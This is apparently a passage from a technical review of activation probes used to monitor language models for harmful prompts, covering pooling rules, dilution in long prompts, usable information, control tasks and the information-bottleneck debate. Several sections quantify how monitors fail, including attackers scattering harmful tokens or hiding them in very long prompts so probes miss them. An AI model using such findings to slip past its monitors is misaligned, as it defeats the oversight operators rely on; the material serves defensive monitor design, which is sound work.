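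Changing the pooling rule after training can itself cause problems. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied a direction fitted on last tokens to every token and took the maximum score. This did worse in every case than reading only the last token, but the direction had never been trained on the other tokens.

### Order, count and co-occurrence

A linear probe gives the same result whether we average the activations before scoring or average the scores afterward, since $w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j w \cdot x_j$. The order matters a lot for a deeper probe, because an MLP applied to the average activation cannot distinguish between sets of activations with the same average. Applying the MLP to each token before pooling can preserve much more information.

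*Deep Sets* (2017) builds a general design on this fact. The design transforms each item, adds up the results, and applies a further network to the total. For example, the transformation could output each token's score and its square. If two scores add up to 5 and their squares add up to 13, the scores must be 2 and 3, but their order is lost. Keeping more scores can require a larger pooled vector. A theorem in *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) shows that $p$ pooled numbers are enough for any continuous function of up to $p$ scores that ignores their order. This guarantee offers no compression, since a prompt of 1,000 tokens would get 1,000 pooled numbers.

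The choice between a sum, a mean and a maximum determines what a pooling design can count. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks that pool over each node's neighbours in a graph. They proved that if each item is first suitably transformed, a sum can distinguish any two different collections of bounded size, even if they differ only in how many copies of each item they contain. A mean preserves only the proportions of the items, and a maximum preserves only which distinct items are present.

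"How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?" includes experiments on Reddit graphs in which every node had the same feature, so only the pattern of connections could identify the class. Networks that pooled with a mean scored 50% on a two-class task and 20% on a five-class task, the same as guessing. Networks that pooled with a sum scored 92.4% and 57.5%.

Prompts are a less extreme case because their activations rarely repeat exactly. If a user pastes the same paragraph twice, the second copy's activations differ from the first's because different text precedes it. Xu and colleagues note that a mean is as powerful as a sum when items rarely repeat. For a probe, the mean's main weakness is therefore likely to be the very small margin between the pooled values of a harmful and a harmless prompt.

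Mean and max pooling can lose whether two properties occur in the same tokens, which covariance pooling can preserve. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when a token belongs to a description of an exploit, another is 1 when the token refers to a real company, and each is 0 otherwise. In one prompt, half the tokens have both properties and half have neither. In another, half have only the first property and half have only the second. The mean of each coordinate is 0.5 in both prompts, and the maximum is 1. But the average product of the two coordinates is 0.5 in the first prompt and 0 in the second. Covariance pooling records these average products. The matrices $L$ and $R$ first reduce each activation to $k$ coordinates, so the result has $k^2$ entries instead of millions.

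Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that covariance pooling strongly outperformed mean pooling when predicting properties of genes from a DNA model's activations. In a separate project to identify disease-causing mutations, Goodfire chose covariance pooling because a mean blurs together features from different positions. However, covariance pooling only multiplies values within the same activation. If the exploit is at token 5 and the company's name is at token 500, covariance pooling can register the combination only if the monitored model has already combined both facts in its activation at some token.

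Hollinsworth and colleagues use a centred version, which subtracts the average before multiplying. This removes any shift that affects every token equally from the covariance, but their probe keeps the mean as a separate set of features. Shuffling the activations leaves the probe's output unchanged, but shuffling the words of the prompt can change it, because the monitored model would compute new activations for the new order. All the order-blind rules in the table therefore retain some information about word order, to the extent that the individual activations already contain it.

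### Ten harmful tokens in a long prompt

How much these differences matter depends on the length of the prompt. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a probe's scores for harmless tokens are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A harmful prompt has the same distribution of scores, except that the scores of 10 adjacent tokens are raised by 3.

Under the mean, the ten tokens raise the pooled score by $30/n$. The pooled score of a harmless prompt has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the separation between the two kinds of prompt is

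$$\frac{30/n}{1/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{30}{\sqrt{n}}$$

standard deviations. That is 3 at 100 tokens, 0.3 at 10,000 and 0.03 at a million. Averaging the squares of the scores, as a one-dimensional form of covariance pooling would, gives $64/\sqrt{n}$. This is about twice as good but shrinks at the same rate, since it too is an average over all the tokens.

Taking the maximum score does not dilute the harmful tokens, whose highest score is typically about 4.5 at any prompt length. But the highest harmless score rises with the number of tokens $n$, roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which is 3.0 at 100 tokens, 4.3 at 10,000 and 5.3 at a million. The formula gives somewhat high values, but the exact median at a million tokens is 4.8, which is still above 4.5. At that length, the highest-scoring token is harmful in only about 3 prompts out of 10.

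A rolling mean over 10 tokens does far better. Averaging ten independent scores reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.32, which lowers the harmless peak at a million tokens from 5.3 to about 1.7. The window covering the ten harmful tokens still averages about 3, well above that peak.

An attention probe can reduce the dilution by learning to give harmful tokens more weight. If the logit $q \cdot x_j$ is 5 higher for harmful tokens than for all the others, each of them receives $e^5$, or 148, times as much weight. Their combined share is

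$$\frac{10e^5}{10e^5 + (n-10)},$$

which is 94% at 100 tokens, 13% at 10,000 and 0.15% at a million. To keep a 94% share at a million tokens, the probe would need an advantage of 14.3 logits.

This decline is a general property of softmax weights. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that if the highest and lowest of $n$ logits differ by $\delta$, no token can have a weight above $e^\delta/n$ at a temperature of 1. They also trained an attention head to pick out the largest of up to 16 items. It did this cleanly at those sizes, but its weights approached an even distribution as the sets grew larger. In the attention heads of two of Google's open Gemma language models, $\delta$ averaged 5.7 and 5.8 on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. An advantage of 5 logits is therefore a plausible order of magnitude, although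 a probe's own attention head may have a different spread.

The table shows the share of harmful prompts each rule would catch if an operator set a separate threshold for each length, allowing false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts.

| Rule | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75% | 2% | 1% |
| Maximum | 93% | 34% | 5% |
| Rolling mean over 10 tokens | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
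| Attention with a 5-logit advantage | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97% |

At a million tokens, the attention probe gives the harmful tokens only 0.15% of the weight, so they raise the pooled score by just 0.004. The probe can still detect them because averaging so many harmless tokens reduces the noise to 0.001. This assumes that no harmless token attracts extra weight. A million tokens of real code would probably include some that do, such as comments about security flaws.

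It also relies on the separate thresholds. If each method used a single threshold, set to allow 1% false alarms at 100 tokens, the attention probe's threshold would be about 0.23, and both it and the mean would miss the attack in the million-token prompt. The maximum would flag harmless million-token prompts, because its threshold would be 3.7 and such a prompt contains about 100 tokens that score higher. For the rolling mean, a threshold of 2 works at all three lengths. At a million tokens, it would catch 99.9% of harmful prompts and flag fewer than 1 in 7,000 harmless ones.

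Kramár and colleagues observed both kinds of failure in tests on Gemini. A mean-pooled linear probe missed nearly all attacks in long prompts. A MultiMax probe, which they had introduced to prevent dilution when harmful content is a small part of a long prompt, caught nearly all of them but raised more false alarms.

### Choosing the window

The rolling mean does well in the example partly because its window is the same length as the attack. McKenzie and colleagues used a 40-token window, which here would cover the ten harmful tokens and 30 harmless ones and average 0.75. The highest average over harmless tokens alone would be about 0.68 in a 10,000-token prompt and 0.83 in a million-token prompt, so the attack would stand out slightly in the shorter prompt but not in the longer one.

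A window that is too short averages out too little noise. The exponential moving average described above reduces noise only about as much as a plain average of three tokens would. Ten harmful tokens would bring it to about 3, but its peak over a million harmless tokens would also be about 3.

The windowed average also requires the harmful tokens to be adjacent. If an attacker scattered the ten tokens through the prompt, a window of ten would typically contain one of them and average 0.3. The mean and the maximum would be unchanged, since neither depends on position.

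A designer can also limit which tokens enter the pool. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* pools only over a chosen set of tokens, which it calls a detection mask. If the mask covered only the 100 tokens around the attack, the mean would regain its separation of 3 standard deviations, but choosing that mask requires knowing where the attack is.

### Where real prompts depart from the example

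Real token scores are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and much of their context. A harmless passage about malware, for example, could have high scores throughout. In the extreme case where every block of ten tokens has one common score, a rolling mean over ten tokens would reduce the noise very little. The harmless peak at a million tokens would then be about $\sqrt{2\ln 100{,}000}$, or 4.8, well above the harmful block's score of about 3. The rolling mean succeeds in the example because harmless high scores are isolated, so operators should expect it to do no better than that on real text.

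The monitored model's own attention changes the example in the mean's favor. By the time a probe reads the activations, attention has copied information from the harmful tokens to later ones, so more than ten scores may be raised. Suppose the attack comes halfway through a million-token prompt and raises each of the 500,000 later scores by just 0.01. The mean then rises by 0.005, which is 5 standard deviations if the scores are independent, compared with 0.03 standard deviations from the ten tokens alone. A maximum or a short rolling mean would barely change. Rules that use every token did best in tests by McKenzie and colleagues, who suggest a similar explanation, that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on context spread across all of it.

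A last-token probe depends entirely on this copying, which can also suffer dilution because the monitored model uses softmax attention too. Veličković and colleagues proved a bound under which a head with a logit spread of 5.7 could give ten tokens at most 0.3% of its weight in a million-token prompt. But spreads vary widely between heads, and the largest they measured in the smaller Gemma model was 14.8. At that spread, the bound for a million-token prompt exceeds 100%, so it sets no limit. A few such heads could carry the request to the last token almost undiluted, if they attend to the request.

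## Information that is present but cannot be read out

A later layer cannot hold more information about the input than an earlier one, yet probes often do better on later layers. Attention can explain this for a probe that reads a single token. But Alain and Bengio also saw probes improve with depth in image networks, where a probe can read a whole layer at once.

Mutual information measures what an ideal reader with unlimited computation could learn from a layer's activations. A linear probe can use only the information that a linear function can extract, so it can perform better on a layer's output than on its input even if the layer loses information.

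### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* replaces the ideal reader with a specified family of readers $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. Each reader $f$ takes an input $x$ and gives a probability $f[x](y)$ to every possible label $y$. The uncertainty that remains for the family is the lowest average loss its members can approach:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big].$$

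Usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ lowers that loss:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the reader receives no input, so it gives the same probabilities every time. The definition also requires that readers be able to ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For linear regression, it equals the fraction of variance explained times the label's variance.

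Suppose the same four equally likely inputs made of +1s and −1s are now labeled by whether both coordinates have the same sign. A linear probe computes $w\cdot x+b$. Its scores for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) average $b$, and so do its scores for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No choice of weights can therefore separate the two groups, and the probe's best prediction is 50% for every input. A linear probe can use 0 bits of information about the label, even though the input determines the label completely.

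Suppose the input then passes through a layer with two units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$. The same-sign inputs become (2, 0) and (0, 2), and both mixed inputs become (0, 0). Merging the two mixed inputs reduces the information about the input from 2 bits to 1.5. But the two outputs add up to 2 for one label and 0 for the other, so a linear probe can read the full bit of information about the label.

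The ReLU is essential to this gain. A linear layer followed by a linear probe is equivalent to a single linear probe, so a linear layer alone can never increase the information that linear probes can use. More generally, a processing step helps a probe or monitor only if it could not have computed that step itself.

Encryption is an extreme case. In the RSA scheme, an encrypted message and the public key together determine the original text, so the encrypted message has as much mutual information with the text's topic as the text does. A reader limited to ordinary language processing can use almost none of that information. Decryption makes nearly all of it usable without adding any. A network's layers can likewise make existing information easier for a probe to use, though on a smaller scale.

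### The dispute over what probing measures

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that probing should estimate the mutual information between a representation and a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They therefore advised always using the best-performing probe, even if it is complex, contrary to the common advice to keep probes simple.

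BERT, a language model from Google, computes its representations from the sentence, so the representations can't contain more information about any property than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same representation, the amounts are equal. Pimentel and colleagues concluded from this that probing for linguistic properties might not be well grounded, and that the field needed a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

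BERT was also compared with a control that was given only the word itself, without its sentence. The estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT than for the control in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher in every language, but by 12% at most.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted the mathematics of mutual information but argued that a probe should measure usable information instead. A representation that gave every sentence its own arbitrary integer would have the same mutual information with every property as BERT's representation does, yet it would be nearly useless. They treated the choice of a family of probes as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property.

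Usable information is a better guide than mutual information for choosing which layer to monitor, because every layer that keeps different inputs distinct has the same mutual information with the label. The advice to use the best available probe still applies to monitors. A researcher might keep a probe weak to learn how the model organizes information, but a monitor's operator only wants the label.

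### What a layer adds to another layer

Hewitt and colleagues also identified a problem with comparing a layer's score to a baseline's. If the baseline reveals each word's most common part of speech, while the layer reveals only the unusual cases, the layer would score worse than the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's would then suggest that the layer contributes nothing.

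Their alternative, conditional probing, trains one probe on the baseline $B$ alone and another on the baseline and the layer's representation $R$ together. The difference estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,R),$$

which is what the layer adds for a reader who already has the baseline.

In ELMo, an older language model with an input layer and two further layers, simple subtraction showed usable information about parts of speech falling from 0.20 bits in the first layer after the input to 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing showed a smaller fall, from 0.22 to 0.20. Half of the apparent loss was therefore of facts about the word itself, which were still available in the input layer. In RoBERTa, a deeper model, part-of-speech information missing from the input layer also remained usable in much later layers than subtraction suggested. Conditioning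 did not change the trend for names or sentiment.

An operator can use the same method to check whether a second layer is worth reading. A layer that scores poorly on its own may still supply information that the first layer lacks.

### Control tasks

A powerful probe might succeed by learning the label rather than by reading something the model has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same in all contexts, and training a probe to predict the tags. Random tags have no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

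| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The wide nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but was much better at memorizing. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to discourage memorization, did not reliably help.

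These accuracies come from sentences outside the training set, but those sentences mostly reuse words from it, so the test doesn't expose memorization as it normally would. Similarly, if a malware name appears in harmful prompts in both the training and test data, a monitoring probe can pass its test by memorizing the name.

A probe can score high on a control task even when the activation contains the real information. To look up a word's random tag, the probe must first identify the word from the activation, and the word is itself evidence about its part of speech. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. Its method, which trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier, reached 74% on a control task. By that measure it would have been the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper's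 explanation is that a representation can still encode what the control task needs when the labels are random.

A control task with random labels tests only for memorization, so high selectivity doesn't show that a probe reads the intended property. The robot probe that tracked the red mug could have had high selectivity, because it had learned a real property that happened to match the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, nonetheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

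The control therefore has to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, leaving position as the only useful clue. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

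### What success and failure establish

If a probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain at least the information it recovered, even if the probe did most of the computation. When a probe fails, the activations may still contain more information than it recovered, because the failure may be due to the probe's own error.

Lower bounds also make it hard to compare layers. Suppose a probe's loss gives a lower bound of 0.6 bits at layer 20 and 0.4 bits at layer 60. The true amounts could both be 0.7 bits, with a larger probe error at layer 60. The difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference between the true amounts. Pimentel and colleagues had this problem when comparing with single words, because their estimate of the gain could be negative although the true gain could not.

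A probe's failure can be misleading, as it was for Wan 2.1, a model that generates videos through a compressed representation called a latent. Earlier researchers had found that a linear probe on this latent could not tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes. A probe on the model's layers could, so they concluded that the layers constructed the information. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) tested the latent again on 360 videos, using probes to pick the possible video from matched pairs.

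Linear probes scored between 50% and 55%, where guessing scores 50%. Ghorbani then replaced the values in each region of the picture with the absolute size of their change from frame to frame, and a linear probe on these sizes scored 78%. The information was already in the latent, but a linear probe can't treat a rise and a fall as the same kind of event. A small neural network trained on only about 290 videos also failed, scoring 54%, so even a nonlinear probe's failure did not show that the information was absent.

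### Present but not used

The lower bound can show that a model holds information that its own answer does not convey. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, write $V$ for the correct answer, $H$ for the activation from which the model produces its answer, and $\hat{Y}$ for the answer it gives. For any probe $f$,

$$I(V;H)-I(V;\hat{Y})\ \ge\ I(V;f(H))-I(V;\hat{Y}).$$

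This follows from the data processing inequality. If the probe's output carries more information about the correct answer than the model's answer does, the right side is positive, so the model's answer must be missing some of the information in its activations. We can conclude this without measuring $I(V;H)$.

The experiments used prompts that assign a word, such as "apple", to one key and a different word to another. After 256 tokens of filler, the prompt asks for the first key's word. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answered correctly 20% of the time. When it chose a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy fell to 39%.

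The result is suggestive, but 74% does not by itself satisfy the inequality, because the inequality covers all the prompts and the probe was scored only on the model's mistakes. Selecting mistakes can reveal part of the answer. For example, if the model chose the wrong one of two words, the other must be right. Karim and colleagues caution that selecting errors may change the uncertainty about the answer, and they treat their conversion of the 74% into bits as a proxy rather than a formal bound.

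Low accuracy does not imply low information. A model that always swapped "yes" and "no" would have zero accuracy, but its answers would carry all the information about the label. A strict certificate must therefore compare the information in the model's answers with the information a probe recovers when tested on all prompts.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, report a similar gap on logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. In 10 of 16 tasks, a probe that read the last token's activation before the model had written anything was more accurate than the model's eventual answer. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on a model with random weights. This probe usually did little better than guessing, but on one set of multiple-choice puzzles it reached 55% and 57% at two difficulty levels, where guessing gives 25%, so the probe's own training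 must account for some of its success on those puzzles. On difficult tasks, strong reasoning models' answers were more accurate than the early probe. Writing out the reasoning is also a form of processing, and it can make information usable that was not usable at the end of the prompt.

An operator can use information in a model's activations that the model itself leaves unused. If the operator asks the model whether a request is harmful, they learn only the information that affects its answer, but a probe on its activations may be able to extract more.

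### A layer that appears better informed than the output

Claims of hidden knowledge depend on reading the output as carefully as the activations. Ghorbani looked for hidden knowledge in diffusion models that turn a sentence, such as "a person jumps forward", into a few seconds of human movement. These models start from random noise and remove it in steps. At every step, the model estimates the finished motion from its activations and the noisy input. Ghorbani recorded the activations and the estimates, and trained probes on them to predict physical properties of the final motion, such as how well balanced the person would be.

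A fifth of the way through, a linear probe on the best layer explained 84% of the variance in balance, compared with 78% for calculating balance directly from the estimate and 72% for a linear probe on the estimate. The layer seemed to contain information about balance that was not yet in the estimate.

But the probes used in this comparison favored the layer. Ghorbani then tuned linear and nonlinear probes for both sources in the same way, and gave the estimate's probes the physical quantities that can be calculated from it. The estimate now explained 89% and the layer 86%. A conditional probe that read both also explained 89%, so the layer added nothing. To check that the method could detect a small contribution, he planted an artificial signal worth half a percentage point in the layer, and the conditional probe found it.

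The tuned result means that the estimate was easier for these probes to use, since it cannot contain more information than its sources. A stronger method of reading the layer could still change the comparison.

One property, the rate at which a jumping body falls, survived the tuning. Adding a layer raised the explained variance from 35% to 43%, but the gain had dropped below 2 percentage points by the time the model was 60% of the way through, as the estimate improved.

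The equivalent test for a language model would compare an activation probe with a text monitor that has been tuned just as carefully. Otherwise, the probe may do better only because the text monitor was poor.

### How deep a probe should be

A deeper probe enlarges the family $\mathcal{V}$. If every probe has an adjustable offset, a larger family that includes the smaller one has at least as much usable information, up to a maximum of the mutual information. In the same-sign example, a probe with two hidden ReLU units could read the label from the raw input by computing the missing layer itself.

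Usable information is defined by the best reader in the family, though, and an operator has to find a good reader from a limited number of examples. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* bounds the error of an estimate from $N$ examples. With probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\big|I_{\mathcal V}-\hat I_{\mathcal V}\big|\ \le\ 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

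Here $B$ limits the size of the log-probabilities, and the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise on $N$ examples. Both terms of the bound typically shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. A richer family has a larger $\mathfrak{R}_N$ and needs more data for the same guarantee.

Even a linear probe is flexible by this standard. With 8,000 coordinates, it can fit any labels on 8,001 examples unless their activations all lie on one hyperplane, so a perfect score on a training set of that size is not evidence that the activations encode those labels. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units raises the number of weights from about 8,000 to about two million.

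Ghorbani's experiments show that training a probe on too little data can lead to the wrong conclusion about a layer. With 25 training prompts, the tuned probe on the layer explained only 62% of the variance in balance, compared with 78% for the direct calculation, which requires almost no training. With about 200 prompts, the same kind of probe reached 86%.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revised the earlier mutual-information account to include this effect in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. Their measure is the information that a learner can extract after seeing a given number of examples, and it can be negative. With very little data, learners did worse with BERT's high-dimensional representations than if they had ignored the input and guessed from label frequencies. As the data grow, the measure approaches usable information. "Ease of extraction" can then be defined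 concretely as how few examples a learner needs.

A probe can gain depth without gaining so much capacity. Hewitt and Liang's probe with 10 hidden units kept nearly all the accuracy of the one with 1,000 and memorized much less. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to describe both the probe and the labels, so added complexity improves the score only if it saves more bits on the labels than it takes to describe.

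An operator can also train a linear and a deeper probe and keep whichever does better on validation data. Ghorbani kept all the motions generated from one prompt on the same side of each split, so a probe could not gain by recognizing the prompt. For a misuse monitor, the equivalent would be keeping all variants of an attack together. Such a split reveals when a deeper probe has memorized individual attacks, but not when it has learned a quirk of the whole dataset, such as harmful prompts all being shorter than harmless ones.

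## Experiments on small and image-recognition networks

Researchers began measuring information loss in trained networks well before anyone used probes as monitors. They studied networks small enough to test on every possible input, and image classifiers whose activations they could turn back into pictures. Later work overturned or narrowed several of the best-known results, often because the original studies had measured how close together activations were rather than how much information they held.

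### Fitting and compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks on inputs of 12 binary digits, so there were 4,096 possible inputs. A fixed rule determined the yes-or-no label for nearly all of them. The main network had fully connected layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Its hidden units applied tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens at −1 and 1.

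Throughout training, they calculated how much information each layer $T$ had about the input, $I(X;T)$, and about the label, $I(T;Y)$. To do this, they sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 and counted how often each combination of bins occurred. A plot of one quantity against the other is called the information plane.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated the experiment with 50 random sets of starting weights and saw the same two phases. The layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), then lost information about the input over thousands more. They called the second phase compression and believed it was largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which updates the weights using small random batches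 of examples.

Their interpretation came from a theory called the information bottleneck, in which the best representation minimizes

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how many bits about the input are worth keeping for one bit about the label. If trained networks approached this ideal, a probe for anything other than the label would recover less and less information as training went on. In networks trained on only 5% of the inputs, the compression phase also removed a significant amount of information about the label.

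### What the bins measured

Tanh never gives two different inputs the same output. For almost any choice of weights, the 4,096 inputs therefore produce 4,096 different activations in every layer, and the true value of $I(X;T)$ stays at 12 bits throughout training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) made this point and showed that the measured curves approach 12 bits as the bins get smaller, so the fall in the original plots had to come from the binning.

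*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019, updating a 2018 conference paper) explained the fall with a single unit, $h = \tanh(wx)$, whose input $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. With 30 bins, the measured information depends on the weight $w$ as follows.

| Weight $w$ | Where the outputs fall | Information after binning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A few bins near zero | 2.6 bits |
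| 1 | Fairly evenly across all 30 bins | 4.9 bits |
| 100 | Nearly all in the two end bins | 1.2 bits |

The unit is invertible at all three weights, so it loses no information in exact arithmetic. Weights usually start small and grow during training, which makes the binned information rise and then fall. A ReLU has no upper limit where its outputs can pile up, so its binned information keeps rising with the weight. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU in the original network, the compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. The same happened in a larger network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

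Saxe and colleagues also tested the other two claims. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every update used the whole training set, so the randomness of the batches did not cause the compression. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data compressed while overfitting, so compression did not guarantee good performance on new inputs.

One of their experiments is more relevant to designing monitors, because it shows that a measure of total information can hide the loss of the detail a probe needs. They trained a linear network on a task with 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the answer and 70 were noise. To get finite values, they calculated the information as if the activations contained a little added noise. Total information about the input showed no compression phase, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell while the network was still learning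 to use the other 30.

### Clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues made the information finite in a different way, by adding random noise to every hidden unit while the network ran. An image classifier made about 50 errors on the MNIST validation images both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05, but about 2,200 when the standard deviation was 0.5.

In the noisy version of the original tanh network, information about the input fell late in training because the activations of inputs with the same label moved closer together, until the noise made them hard to distinguish. When a constraint on the weights prevented this clustering, the information loss almost disappeared, and test accuracy was slightly higher, at 98% compared with 97%.

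Goldfeld and colleagues disagreed with the 2018 paper about the role of the activation function. They found that a purely linear network could compress, and so could a small network of leaky ReLUs, which do not flatten out at either end. Flattening is therefore one of several causes of clustering. Both groups agree that the binned figure for a noiseless network does not show information being destroyed.

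For their image classifier, Goldfeld and colleagues recorded only whether each unit's output was positive, which is the coarsest possible binning. The measured information still stayed close to 13.3 bits in every layer throughout training, even though the network used max pooling twice. That is the base-2 logarithm of 10,000, the number of validation images, so nearly every image had its own pattern of positive and negative units. This information survived even though, after just one epoch, images of the same digit were clearly closer together in the two fully connected layers than images of different digits.

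The 13.3 bits are also the maximum possible for 10,000 images. Reaching it means that the images remained distinguishable, but a layer could lose a great deal of detail about handwriting and still give each image a different pattern.

### Where the debate stands

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided having to choose bins by studying quantized networks, whose units can output only a limited set of values. This let them calculate the information exactly for a given set of inputs. The output layer compressed in every experiment, but whether hidden layers did so depended on the activation function. In his thesis that year, Shwartz-Ziv still described training as a fast fitting phase followed by slow compression.

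Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) argued in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* that most experiments also had too little data. A layer of 20 on-off units has about a million possible patterns. If each of 10,000 images produces a different one, the estimate is 13.3 bits, whatever the true figure is. They calculated that 10,000 images are enough for a layer of about ten on-off units. Some of the experiments by Lorenzen and colleagues used eight units with 256 possible values each, for which a reliable estimate could require around $10^{35}$ samples.

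They therefore trained 375 networks with on-off hidden units and mostly measured layers of ten units or fewer. In a large majority of the experiments, the information at the end of training was at least 25% below its peak, but this compression had no consistent relationship with accuracy. The rank correlation between retained information and accuracy was −0.76 for one design trained on MNIST, where networks that compressed more tended to be more accurate, and +0.86 for another trained on pictures of clothing, where they tended to be less accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can have little information about its input either because it has dropped irrelevant details or because it has learned little about the task.

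*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) also summarizes the literature as showing that networks can perform well on new data without clear compression, and can compress but still perform badly. The two-phase account therefore has little support as a general explanation of why deep networks work, and it gives no reason to assume that a well-trained model has erased whatever its training task did not require.

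### Rebuilding images from activations

Another way to find out what a layer retains is to try to reconstruct the input from it. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this in the mid-2010s by starting with an arbitrary image and adjusting it until its activations matched those of the original. Dosovitskiy and Brox instead trained a second network to produce the image directly from the activations. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) summarizes this work as showing that early layers preserve photographic detail, while deeper layers preserve content that depends less and less on the image's exact details. Dosovitskiy and Brox could still recover colors and rough outlines from the late layers, and even from the probabilities the classifier gave to each class.

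Both methods need some knowledge of what natural images look like, so a reconstruction can contain plausible detail that came from this knowledge instead of the activations. A blurred reconstruction, like a failed probe, doesn't prove that the activations lack the detail. Each reconstruction shows the combined effect of all the layers up to that point, so it can't show which layer caused a loss.

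Spiridonov and colleagues avoided that last problem by testing one layer at a time. A convolutional layer computes each of its outputs from a small patch of the previous layer's output. For each layer, they collected 40,000 of these patches, trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the layer's output, and measured the fraction of variance explained ($R^2$) on 8,000 more.

The study covered nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In seven of them, $R^2$ was about 1.0 in the first layer that reads more than one position at a time and between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. In MobileNetV2, $R^2$ fell only to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 in the second-to-last such layer to 0.79 in the last.

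Spiridonov and colleagues found a better predictor of the loss than depth. They counted how many independent directions were needed to account for 98% of the variance in a layer's input, and divided this by the layer's number of outputs. When the result was below 1, the layer had enough outputs for nearly everything it received, and $R^2$ was close to 1 at any depth. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, has four layers that each reduce 1,152 numbers to 128. The table shows how they differ.

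| Layer | Directions per output | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

An operator therefore can't judge how much information is lost from the number of inputs and outputs alone. The same applies to a probe that reduces 8,000 coordinates to 100, because the loss depends partly on how many of the 8,000 vary independently across real prompts.

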